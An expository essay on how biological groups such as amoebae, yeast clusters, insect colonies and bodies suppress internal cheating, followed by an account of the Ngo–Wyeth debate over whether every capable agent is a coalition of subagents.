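- *A common route to reproduction*: a part can pass on its genes only if the whole reproduces.
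- *Division of labour*: the parts specialise, so none of them manages well alone.
- *Policing*: some parts stop others from reproducing at the group's expense.

Some transitions joined unrelated organisms. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, follows David Queller in calling these transitions *egalitarian* and those that join relatives *fraternal*. Animals and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions. The complex cells that make up animals and plants arose through an egalitarian one, in which a single-celled organism engulfed another. The descendants of the engulfed organism are now mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

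### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene can spread by making its carrier help others. It depends on *relatedness*, which is 1 between genetically identical cells, 1/2 between parent and offspring or full siblings, and 1/4 between half-siblings. In the version Bourke gives, selection favours staying at home to raise siblings over leaving to breed if

b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring),

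where b is the number of extra siblings the helper can raise and c is the number of offspring it gives up.

Suppose a young insect could raise three offspring by itself or help its mother raise four more young. If the young are full siblings, helping scores 4 × 1/2 = 2 and leaving scores 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so selection favours helping. If the mother has since mated with another male, the young are half-siblings and helping scores only 4 × 1/4 = 1, so selection favours leaving.

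When an animal is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring, selection favors helping whenever it adds more siblings than the offspring the helper gives up. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a female founded the colony after mating with one male and never mated again. Cells in a clone are also equally related to their sister cells and their own offspring, with a relatedness of 1. A gene therefore spreads equally well whichever cell reproduces, as long as the body leaves as many descendants as possible.

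### Amoebae that cheat

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* usually lives in the soil as single cells. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into one body. About 20% of them die to form a stalk, and the other 80% become spores on top of it. Cells from different families can join the same body, so a family can gain by supplying more than its share of the spores and less than its share of the stalk.

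In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (2011), Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and others tested what happens when such cheating gives an advantage. They started 24 lines from a single ancestor and put each line through 31 rounds of growth and starvation, about 290 generations. Each round began with a million thoroughly mixed spores, so a new mutant was usually among cells it could exploit.

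Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, found that in 19 of the 24 lines, the evolved cells cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer build a fruiting body (the stalk with its spores), and in one line 69% could not. Mixtures with more of these clones produced fewer spores.

Walker and colleagues then looked for the mutations responsible and found small changes in 29 genes. Only one gene had changed more than once, with ten different small mutations and five larger ones. In another experiment, where the cells never formed a fruiting body, mutants that couldn't build one barely increased, so their advantage probably came from cheating.

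In another experiment from the 2011 work, described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, the researchers repeatedly restarted each of 90 separate lines from one randomly chosen amoeba. After almost a thousand generations, every line could still build fruiting bodies. They used this result to set an upper limit on how often destructive mutations appear, then calculated that cheats would not ruin a colony grown from a single cell, even if it had as many cells as a blue whale.

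That conclusion rests partly on a calculation, since the 90 lines never formed bodies during the experiment. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) directly compared two variants of a fungus, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that couldn't. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that couldn't fuse but fell in every line that could, where spore yield dropped threefold on average.

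Wild amoebae fit the same explanation. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, found that natural groups are too closely related for destructive cheats to spread, and researchers have found none in more than 2,000 wild clones. But relatedness can also affect evolution in other ways. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains and found that one took over every population at high relatedness, while three dominated at low relatedness. Cheating did not explain the difference.

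Lineages whose groups grow from one cell have also become fully dependent on group life more often than others. Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Group Formation Relatedness and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 17 lineages whose cells form groups. Nine of the 12 lineages whose groups are clones can live only as multicellular organisms, compared with none of the five whose groups may mix cells from different families.

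### Clusters of yeast

William Ratcliff and colleagues selected for multicellular life in the laboratory by letting yeast settle in a liquid and moving only the bottom fraction to fresh food. Clusters of cells sink faster than single cells. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* reports that snowflake-shaped clusters dominated the populations after a few transfers.

*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains how this can happen in as little as seven days. A single mutation stops new cells from separating from their mother cells, so the cluster grows in branches. When crowding breaks off a branch, the new cluster descends from the one cell at its base. A cheating mutant therefore soon ends up in a cluster with only its own descendants, where it has no other lineage to exploit. The cluster's branching shape produces this single-cell stage,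 so the yeast limits cheating without a special defence.

A later experiment repeated the result in ten populations of another yeast species, which diverged from the first about 100 million years ago. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that clusters evolved in all ten within about 70 generations, but single-celled free-riders persisted. In other work, 600 rounds of selection made snowflake clusters up to 20,000 times larger.

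Growth from one cell isn't always an advantage, though. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared snowflake yeast with yeast that forms clumps when separate cells stick together. Over 24 weeks of selection for fast settling, the clumping yeast became 12 times as fast as at the start, while the snowflake yeast became only 1.3 times as fast. So groups that can mix different families may still improve quickly in a trait under selection. But *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selection for settling doesn't copy any particular pressure in nature.

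### Policing in insect colonies

Workers in a bee colony are less closely related than cells in a body, and many of them can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, use Hamilton's rule to predict how many workers would lay eggs if nothing stopped them. Suppose that e workers lay eggs, w workers don't, and workers have a relatedness of r to each other. In a large colony, another worker gains by switching to laying eggs if

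(1/e) × (1 − r) > (1/w) × 2r.

The left side is her gain from replacing other males with her own sons. The right side is what she loses because the colony has one worker fewer and raises fewer young. A son counts as 1 and a sister or nephew as r, on a scale that allows for how much each sex contributes to later generations. Workers stop switching when the two sides are equal, which happens when the share that lay eggs is

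(1 − r)/(1 + r).

If the queen has mated once, the relatedness between workers (r) is 0.75 and the predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14%. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so r is about 0.3 and the predicted share is 54%. Yet in a honeybee colony with a queen, at most one worker in a thousand lays eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers attribute the gap to *policing*, in which workers kill most of the eggs that other workers lay. A worker who lays eggs therefore deprives the colony of her labour but gains almost no sons.

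When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of the workers lay eggs. This is close to the prediction, but the comparison isn't perfect because a colony without a queen will soon die, so its workers also have less to gain by continuing to work.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. The more effectively a species policed workers' eggs, the fewer of its workers had active ovaries (a correlation of −0.94). Species with more closely related workers had more workers that laid eggs, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone restrained egg-laying. But in colonies without a queen, more closely related workers laid fewer eggs. Kinship therefore seems to restrain workers when there is no policing, but policing has a stronger effect where it exists. Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation can't prove what caused the restraint.

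Policing can benefit the workers who do it. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375 if the queen has mated once, but only about 0.15 if the queen has mated ten times. A honeybee worker therefore does better when the queen's sons replace her sisters' sons. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have neglected another explanation, that the colony suffers when workers lay eggs instead of working. An analysis of 50 species found no effect of relatedness on who produced the males, but a later analysis of more species found one. Workers also police each other in some species whose queens mate once, so relatedness can't be the whole explanation.

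Workers also police larvae by controlling their food. Honeybee workers raise queens in special cells and give other female larvae too little food to become queens. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, future queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, where workers can't control their food. Up to 20% of the females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and workers kill the surplus. The calculated share for a species whose queens mate once is also 20%.

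Enforcement gives members a reason to evade it. Some honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like the queen's. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen. In one species of stingless bee, females in small worker cells can develop into dwarf queens. Dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens but head only 22% of the colonies.

### Cheats inside the body

Unity isn't complete even inside an animal, because its genes don't all reach the next generation by the same route. A gene that a father carries in one copy normally reaches half his sperm. Some genes, called *meiotic drive* genes, raise their share by sabotaging the sperm that don't carry them. Suppose such a gene gets into 90% of the working sperm but reduces the father's offspring by 20%. Compared with an ordinary gene's share of 0.5, it gets

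0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,

so it can spread even though it harms the animal. Mitochondria pass from mothers to their young, so a mitochondrial gene gains nothing from sons. It can therefore spread by favouring daughters, even when other genes in the same animal would do better with more sons.

All the cells in a body start with the same genes, but each division can introduce a mutation, and some mutations lead to cancer by making a cell divide when it shouldn't. A tumour partly reverses the transition to a multicellular body, because its cells multiply even though this harms the body. The reversal is usually short-lived, because the tumour almost always dies with the patient and the next generation starts again from a single cell without the tumour's mutations.

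Bourke points out that small early organisms went through few cell divisions, so such mutations would have been very rare. Large bodies, which take more cell divisions to build, need more protection. Growth from a single cell gives the parts a shared interest at the start, but it doesn't guarantee they will keep it for life.

### Signals that join cells

Kinship explains why cells gain nothing by competing, but not how they coordinate. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposed that signals between cells let them pursue larger goals than any cell could pursue alone. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits, while a group can maintain the shape of a limb. If a salamander loses a leg, its cells rebuild the leg and stop when it is complete. If a researcher grafts a tail where a leg should be, the tail slowly turns into a leg.

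Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes stress as one of the signals that bind parts together. Stress here measures how far a cell is from its target state, like the error in Powers's control systems. Suppose a cell is in the wrong place, but its neighbours are already in place and have no reason to move. If the misplaced cell leaks stress molecules, its neighbours can't distinguish them from their own, so they become more willing to move, even though each is only reducing its own stress.

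Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, tested this idea in a simulation. Each embryo was a grid of black and white cells, and the target was a picture of a smiling face. A cell was stressed if its colour was wrong for its position. The researchers compared three populations:

- In one, stressed cells could move and share their stress. A correctly placed cell that received this signal opened a temporary channel to let the stressed cell through.
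- In another, stressed cells could move but not share stress, so they got stuck when they met a correctly placed cell.
- In the last, cells couldn't move, and only mutations changed the picture.

In every generation, the researchers selected the 10% of embryos that developed closest to the target and filled the population with mutated copies of them. On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, the population that shared stress reached the target face by about generation 400. After 1,000 generations, embryos with immobile cells scored 0.975 out of 1, while embryos whose cells could move but not share stress scored 0.91. Movement without sharing helped at first but led to little improvement in the embryos' genes.

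Sharing also extended a cell's influence. In the first step of development, a moving cell displaced others up to 30 positions away with sharing and up to 5 without it. But on a 50 by 50 grid, no population reached the target in 1,000 generations, and populations with sharing did no better than those with immobile cells.

Much of the advantage on the smaller grids comes from the rules. A correctly placed cell loses nothing by opening a channel, because the stressed cell passes through without displacing it. The simulation therefore compares cells that can get past obstacles without displacing them with cells that can't. The cells also never have opposed goals, since each has one correct colour for its position and all the positions together make the face. The simulation shows that a signal can help parts coordinate, but not that it can overcome a conflict between them.

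#### Whether cells have goals

Saying that a cell has a goal may be misleading, because the word can suggest foresight or feeling that nobody has demonstrated in cells. A simulated cell has only a mark that shows whether its colour is right, and a real cell responds to chemicals, so we could describe both without mentioning what they want.

Defenders of Levin's view can reply that the word "goal" is useful because it helps us predict what happens after a disturbance. Shreesha and Levin argue that models in which cells follow local rules without correcting errors miss how tissues reach the same shape by different paths. Someone who knows that a salamander's tissue tends towards a complete leg can predict that it will stop growing once the leg is complete, without tracing every chemical. The tissue therefore fits the predictive definition of an agent, although a thermostat also corrects errors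 and fits it almost as well.

The reply is weaker for the simulation, because the researchers built the goal into it. They also found that maps of stress during development didn't reveal which picture the cells were making. An observer could still identify the goal by scrambling the embryo several times and seeing the same face return, which is better evidence of a goal than stress at any one moment.

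### Freedom at lower levels

In Levin's account, a body adapts partly because its cells can adapt. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) offers a proof that adaptability at one level limits adaptability at the level above. Bennett describes a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and an organism. Each layer has a *policy*, which constrains what the layer does. A policy's *weakness* is the number of more specific courses of action it leaves open.

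Suppose a policy at the lower layer leaves three courses open. Each can supply at most one term for describing what happens at the layer above. A statement there is a selection from these terms, so there are at most 2³ = 8 statements. A policy at the higher layer can't leave more courses open than there are statements. Bennett's *Law of the Stack* is therefore

U + C ≤ 2ⁿ.

Here n is the weakness of the lower layer's policy, and C is the number of correct outputs at the higher layer. U, Bennett's measure of adaptability, is the largest number of courses beyond those C outputs that a correct policy at the higher layer can leave open.

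The theorem sets only an upper limit, so giving cells more freedom doesn't guarantee that the organism becomes more adaptable. The limit also rises quickly, and is already more than a million when the lower layer has 20 possible courses of action. Restricting cells may therefore still leave the limit too high to matter.

Bennett also uses policies to describe how a group can break down. Suppose sales can work with plan A or B, and the workshop can work with B or C, so only B suits both. If the director forbids B, each department can still function, but they no longer have a plan in common. Bennett calls this kind of breakdown "cancer-like" purely by analogy, and recommends constraining parts as little as the task allows.

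Bennett's model can show how excessive control leaves parts without a workable joint plan. Honeybees seem to show the opposite problem, since workers compete more when policing stops. The model can't explain why a part would abandon a joint plan that works, because no part in it can gain by making another worse off. A colony has to leave its workers enough freedom to find food while stopping them from benefiting by laying eggs.

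### Removing conflict and suppressing it

A single-cell stage removes most conflict because it gives the parts the same interests. Policing leaves their interests different but keeps them from gaining by competing. So when policing stops, honeybee workers start laying eggs, whereas healthy cells in a clone gain nothing from competing even if no other cell restrains them.

Biologists disagree about how much conflict had to be overcome when these groups first formed. According to Bourke, Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict had almost no role in the origin of multicellular bodies or of insect colonies with permanent workers, because potential helpers in both cases were as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring. On this view, policing arose later and affected only how colonies developed.

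Bourke agrees about bodies, but adds that earlier transitions had already brought selfish genes under control. He disagrees about colonies, mainly because their members can compete to replace the founding queen. Each daughter has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own offspring but only 1/4 to a full sister's, so each does best if she becomes the next queen. Cells in a clone don't have this conflict because each has a relatedness of 1 to every other cell's offspring. Equal relatedness to siblings and offspring can therefore make helping worthwhile without removing every conflict.

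Unrelated members can't rely on shared descent or a single-cell stage, but they can meet the other conditions. Mitochondria and their host cells had different ancestors, yet neither can now reproduce without the other. Mitochondria normally come from only one parent, so different lineages rarely compete inside the same cell. This removes much of the conflict even though the partners aren't kin. Some conflict remains over the sex of offspring, because mitochondria are usually passed on only through daughters, while nuclear genes are passed on through both sexes.

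Policing also works between species. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but can cheat by eating the larger fish's mucus. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that the larger fish chase cheats, which then eat less mucus. Soybean plants cut off resources to root bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen. In these cases, the enforcer benefits directly, so policing can evolve even when the partners are unrelated. The partners also divide their labour, but this doesn't prevent cheating by itself, since a cleaner that is good at removing parasites can still eat mucus.

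A furniture maker can create the same conditions by dividing the work, fining departments that withhold their plans, and tying everyone's pay to the firm's profits. Shared profits give the staff something like a common route to reproduction. But unlike a mitochondrion, which can't leave its cell, a joiner can leave for another firm.

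## Whether every capable agent is a coalition

Animals consist of cells because their ancestors were single cells, but an engineer who builds an agent doesn't have to start from smaller agents. Richard Ngo thinks that any agent able to learn new concepts in a hard domain, including an engineered one, will consist of subagents whose aims and ideas the others only partly share. On this view, a coalition is the normal form of a capable mind, and an agent with one fixed goal is a special case.

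Cole Wyeth, another researcher in agent foundations, disputed the claim in an exchange with Ngo. Both accept that some agents contain subagents, but they disagree about whether a capable agent must contain them and whether they would affect its behavior.

### From several models to several subagents

Ngo's argument starts with knowledge and reaches goals only at the end. It has four steps:

1. In a hard domain, no single set of concepts captures everything that matters.
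2. Merging several sets into one loses some of what they tracked.
3. An agent that has to cope with surprises therefore does better to keep several sets and let each of them contest decisions.
4. A set of concepts that contests decisions on behalf of its own aims is a subagent.

The first step is based on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, where Ngo argues that even our best models of the world are only partly true. A spherical model of the Earth works well for astronomy but very badly for deciding where to ski. One reader replied that a single model can handle this if it tracks context and the size of its errors. The Earth's radius is about 6,371 km and Everest is less than 9 km high, so mountains change the distance to the centre by less than 0.15%. A sphere with a height map added works for both astronomy and skiing.

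That works because we already know how the two descriptions fit together. General relativity and quantum mechanics are a harder case because they conflict. Each describes a great deal accurately, and physicists have to use both without a single theory that contains them.

For the second step, Ngo compares merging sets of concepts to merging political factions, where the new party usually ignores something that one of the factions cared about. Suppose the furniture maker replaces its departments' separate records with a single profit forecast for each product. The forecast would leave out a joiner's sense that some of the oak is still too damp to use.

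The third step is about plans that look good only in the terms used to make them. Sales might plan to double exports by drying the oak for half as long. The joiner can't fault the financial reasoning, but knows that tables made from under-dried oak split. Ngo wants an agent to contain parts that can object in this way, even to plans they can't understand.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 bad plans and wrongly approves 1% of them, so ten get through. If a second model catches 90% of bad plans, and its mistakes are unrelated to the planner's, only one gets through on average. This protection depends on the two models making different mistakes, but the second model doesn't need goals, just as a smoke alarm can protect a cook without having any.

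So the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Ngo's main reason for it is that goals depend on concepts. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul to heaven, and who later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer could drop the goal, adapt it (by trying to avoid torture while alive, for example), or keep acting on increasingly convoluted guesses about what would matter if God existed after all. Ngo suggests treating the old goal as an interested party that bargains over how much of the goal survives.

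This explains why separate sets of concepts might come with separate aims, but it doesn't show that they must. A physicist who switches between two conflicting theories usually has the same aim when using either.

### Chess engines and AIXI

Wyeth's simplest counterexample is a basic chess engine. It searches through possible moves, assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote. Its representation of the board is separate from its goal, and none of its parts is an agent.

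His other example is an approximation of *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives a program of length n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all these programs. No real computer could run it, but a rough approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, has learned a wide variety of games from scratch. MC-AIXI-CTW has one set of beliefs, one reward signal and no subagents.

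These examples refute the claim that every agent is a coalition. They are weaker evidence against Ngo's claim about hard domains, because chess and simple games don't require an agent to invent new concepts.

Ngo agrees that an agent can be too capable to need a coalition. The chess program Stockfish will play a move that goes against all ordinary chess wisdom because it has calculated so many continuations that the move almost certainly works. Checking the move against rules of thumb would add little, though he notes that even Stockfish can be vulnerable to engines based on neural networks. He therefore expects coalitions and AIXI-like agents to become the same thing at the limit of ability. Reaching that limit would require planning in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which he thinks is well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

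Wyeth then asked whether coalitions are simply a good way to approximate an agent with one set of beliefs and one goal. If so, Ngo's claim is only about internal structure, and Wyeth finds that version plausible. Ngo said no, arguing that we don't yet know what it means to approximate such an agent in realistic conditions, because the standard theory describes agents that can't learn new concepts.

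*Against strong bayesianism* supports him on this point with the example of Blockhead, an imaginary machine that answers every question correctly by looking up the answer in an impossibly large table. Blockhead gets the right answers without doing anything like thinking, so an "idealised version" of a process may be a different kind of thing from the process itself. AIXI may be related to human reasoning as Blockhead is to conversation. If it is, that shows only that the standard theory leaves something out, and the missing part might not involve subagents.

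Wyeth also pointed to machine learning, where the most capable systems don't look much like coalitions. Nobody builds a top game-playing program by combining ten others. Random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, work well for some problems, but the trees are weak and there is only one level of them. He added that *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each input to a few specialised blocks of a network, didn't seem worthwhile. That point is now out of date, since many large language models use the design. But the "experts" are blocks of one network that developers train together on one objective, so their success gives Ngo's view little support. Ngo chose not to argue about machine learning or biology, because he thought his and Wyeth's intuitions differed too much for them to settle the disagreement in writing.

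### Where the division stops

If every agent consisted of agents, the division would never end. Wyeth called this untenable. He also asked what would stop us from describing any lump of matter as a coalition of cooperating molecules.

Endless division is harmless in Lee and colleagues' model because the subagents are only probability distributions. Ngo's subagents are supposed to exist, so he needs a stopping point. He says the division ends in parts whose tasks are too narrow to require new concepts, such as recognising shapes or picking up a cup. He is willing to describe the cup-lifter as a utility maximiser that looks only one second ahead. It gets a utility of 1 if it picks up the cup, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over.

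Suppose that a dry hand picks up the cup 90% of the time and knocks it over 5% of the time. Reaching is then worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.4,

which is better than doing nothing. If the hand is wet, and the figures are 80% and 15%, reaching is worth −0.7. A simple rule never to reach with wet hands would produce the same behaviour. For tasks this small, Ngo says, the difference between a planner and a rule of thumb is much less clear.

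Another way to end the division is to let agency fade out from level to level. This is how *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets Michael Levin's claim that all intelligence is collective. If we could score agency, each system would consist of parts that score slightly lower. Suppose a person scores 100. If the score drops by at least 5 at each level, there can be at most 20 levels below the person. But if the drops are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, they never total more than 10, and the division goes on forever with every part scoring above 90. Fading therefore ends the division only if the drops don't become too small.

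Wyeth repeats an observation by Scott Garrabrant that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a cell does. If so, agency decreases from the animal to its organs, then increases from the organs to their cells. This counts against any theory in which every level has the same structure.

Wyeth also doubts that animals are made of cells because coalitions are more robust. A cell takes in food and gets rid of waste through its surface. If it doubles in width, its surface becomes four times as large but its volume becomes eight times as large, so each unit of volume has half as much surface. Large animals therefore need many cells, whether or not the cells have any agency. Computers don't face this limit in the same way, and their transistors aren't agents.

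### The Portuguese man o' war

The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of many small animals, though it looks like a jellyfish. Some form a float, while others catch prey, digest food or reproduce, and none can survive alone. It seems an ideal example of a coalition.

Wyeth uses it to argue the opposite. The members work together so well that a casual observer never suspects there is more than one animal. He thinks agents that form such a tight group become parts of a larger machine with one purpose. Someone who wants to predict the animal's behaviour can treat it as a single agent and ignore its members. For Ngo's theory to matter to an outside observer, subagents would have to be large enough to negotiate, and their compromises would have to produce behaviour that a single utility maximiser wouldn't show.

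The man o' war fits the predictive definition of an agent well, but it is a weak test of how opposed goals affect agency. It grows by budding from one fertilised egg, so its members are genetically almost identical and their goals hardly conflict. A honeybee colony is a better test. It also looks like one agent for most of its life, but an observer who had ignored its members would not expect so many workers to start laying eggs when the queen dies. A coalition can therefore go unnoticed in normal conditions and still affect behaviour when conditions change.

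### Rule by one member

Wyeth accepts that subagents bargaining as Garrabrant describes would form a true coalition, because a group that maximises a product of utilities can violate the independence axiom. But he thinks such a group would be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random, and the group would then behave like an ordinary utility maximiser.

Ngo replied that choosing a leader by lot is very far from Pareto optimal. This is true whenever a good compromise exists. Suppose again that Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If they draw lots and the winner takes everything, each expects 15, while splitting the cake gives each 20. But with the ten cakes, drawing lots is worth as much to each person as getting five, so neither gains by splitting them instead.

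Alice and Bob could also get their 20 each from a single utility maximiser that gives them equal weight, so avoiding the lottery doesn't require a lasting coalition. Ngo objects that this arrangement depends on trust, and compares it to a marriage in which one partner makes every decision but takes full account of the other's wishes. Their decisions would never clash, but the other partner couldn't be sure that their wishes would continue to count. People therefore keep some power for themselves, even though this is less efficient, and countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

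He adds that coalitions are more stable than dictatorships, because countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by those that don't. One reader replied that democracies began to dominate only in the eighteenth century, and might lose their advantage if AI took over most work. A few centuries of rivalry between countries is also weak evidence about minds.

The argument from trust also assumes that the parts existed first and had to agree to join. In a comment on *Coalitional agency*, Ngo credits Garrabrant with convincing him that he had conflated the idea that an agent has obligations to existing agents with the idea that large agents grow by merging smaller ones. A large agent can also create new subagents to do particular jobs. It doesn't have to win the trust of subagents it built to obey, so an agent that grows this way has less reason to share power.

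### What Wyeth came to doubt

Wyeth later came to agree more with Ngo on one point. He became increasingly convinced that *Bayesianism* is not a complete theory of intelligence. Bayesianism is the view that an ideal reasoner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule. Wyeth had lost confidence in *realizability*, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. An agent that is part of the universe is much smaller than the universe, so it may have no hypothesis that is exactly true.

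A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and finds them equally likely. In fact, the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 60% are

(0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ ÷ (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

to 1. The agent is almost certain of something false and will never notice the pattern, however long it watches.

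Wyeth now regards Bayesian updating as one good method among several for combining expert advice. He sees advantages in methods that use *partial experts*, which make predictions about only some questions. For example, if a coin always landed tails after heads, an expert that made predictions only after heads, and always predicted tails, would never be wrong. He still endorses Bayesian updating when an agent can list a reasonable set of hypotheses that includes the truth.

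This brings him close to the first three steps of Ngo's argument, since partial experts resemble sets of concepts that each work in some contexts, but he remains unconvinced that coalitional agency is the right direction. An expert that predicts what happens after a coin lands heads has no aims, and the reasons for listening to it don't require it to have any.

*Why I'm not a Bayesian* describes a method that comes closer to subagents, *Garrabrant induction*, in which imaginary traders bet on statements. A trader's earnings could measure how true its model is. Ngo points out that the traders can act strategically towards each other, which makes them more like agents than ordinary models are. But they do so because the method rewards them with money, which other ways of combining predictions don't do.

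### Dividing an agent into functions

A rival proposal, inspired partly by the work of the researcher Eric Drexler, divides agents into functions that need not be agents themselves. An agent has goals, it is aware of its situation, it can plan, and it can carry out its plans. One system can supply some of these while another supplies the rest, as in the following cases:

| | Goals | Awareness | Planning | Action |
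|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client and life coach | client | client | coach | client |
| Company and its board | company | board | board | company |
| Employer and web designer | employer | both | both | designer |
| Patient in a coma and doctor | patient | doctor | doctor | doctor |

The company here is only a legal entity. Its goal is to make money for its shareholders, and it can sign contracts and appoint a chief executive, but it cannot plan anything by itself. The board does all its thinking, and the company and board together behave as an agent.

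Something also has to connect the functions and pass information between them. The proposal calls this *scaffolding*, which can be anything from a shared data format to the rules that keep an executor faithful to a will.

On this view, the division can stop after one step. A basic chess engine divides into a scoring formula that represents its goal, a record of the board, a search procedure and a routine that outputs moves. None of these parts is an agent, so there is no regress. But the theory then describes the parts and the whole with different kinds of object, so it does not meet Kulveit's first demand.

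Most of the examples in the table are imperfect, because coaches, directors and doctors have goals of their own. We expect them to set those goals aside, and we call it a "conflict of interest" when they may not. A spade and a route planner are better examples. The spade supplies only a means of action, and the route planner can find the quickest way to the airport without wanting anyone to go there. People can also plan for a goal they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in.

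Whether a general-purpose planner could be free of goals is less certain. Even according to the proposal, developers may find it hard to build one without accidentally including aims that distort its plans. In some agents, the functions may also be too tangled to separate. So the proposal describes a range of possible agents and leaves open which would work best.

### What would count as a subagent

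The same dispute arises over human minds. Kulveit finds it useful to think of a person as a superagent whose parts can relate to it in different ways. He says some people seem to have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. He tries to reach arrangements in which his own desires "trust the whole". He told one reader that he expects the first human-level AI to be composite, as a human mind is.

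The reader objected that several agents are a very poor model of a single mind. They wrote that the idea has been familiar since Minsky but is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. In their view, a mind has separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but calling those components agents isn't very useful.

Kulveit's examples don't settle whether every capable agent is a coalition, because "she suppresses her wish to paint" and "her inner dictator silences the painter" describe the same person. To choose between these descriptions, we need a standard for subagents that some parts don't meet. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports Ngo's private suggestion that a part is a subagent only if it has *situational awareness*, meaning that it responds strategically to its position in the wider world to advance its purposes.

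We can test this by changing a part's prospects while keeping its usual inputs the same. If the part is strategic, it should behave differently. The test resembles Jørgensen and colleagues' condition for a non-trivial agent.

A kidney doesn't qualify as an agent because it responds only to what reaches it. It constantly adjusts to the salt and water in the blood, and if a surgeon removes one kidney, the other grows to do more of the work. But when a person decides to donate a kidney to a relative, that kidney keeps filtering blood as before, even though the decision completely changes its future.

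A cell is harder to classify. A white blood cell pursuing a bacterium changes direction when the bacterium does, so it responds to its surroundings much more flexibly than a kidney does. But it can't represent the body it belongs to or its own position in that body. Cheating amoebae do seem to exploit their position in a group, but their strategy evolved over many generations, and no single amoeba worked it out. A cell therefore qualifies only if we count a strategy produced by evolution as the cell's own. Levin's account requires only that cells pursue goals by responding to signals.

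Most habits are clearly not agents. Someone who bites their nails without thinking may stop if they wear gloves, and the habit does nothing to get the gloves off. A craving can look more strategic. A smoker who has thrown away his cigarettes may find a reason to walk past the tobacconist. We could say that the craving is an agent and planned the route, or that the smoker has two goals and used his ordinary ability to plan to pursue one of them. Only the first description implies that the craving would work around his precautions without his knowledge if he tried to stop himself. One of Ngo's readers doubts that this happens much, and thinks that a person is one agent whose goals compete for attention, but not very strategically.

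A government department passes this test easily. If a minister starts planning to merge it with another, the department can look for allies, publish figures that show its value and delay the work needed for the merger, even though its daily tasks haven't changed. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that survival becomes the main goal of any group of more than about 1,000 people. Members of such a group can't communicate enough to agree on anything complicated, so they converge on keeping the group as it is. The argument is informal, but if it is right, large departments will pass this test more reliably than they will serve the purposes in their founding laws.

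Ngo's standard is demanding enough to exclude some of his own examples. The part that picks up a cup plans only one second ahead and has no information about the rest of the mind, so it isn't a subagent by this standard, and neither is a part that recognises shapes. Dividing a mind into subagents therefore has a natural stopping point, but much of the mind's lower structure has to be explained as functions rather than agents. The standard suits larger parts better. Ngo has said that many important human subagents are so sophisticated that any description of one would also have to describe a whole person. If a mind contains parts like that, they would meet the standard as easily as a government department does, but so far nobody has shown how to tell such a part from a person who has changed their mind.
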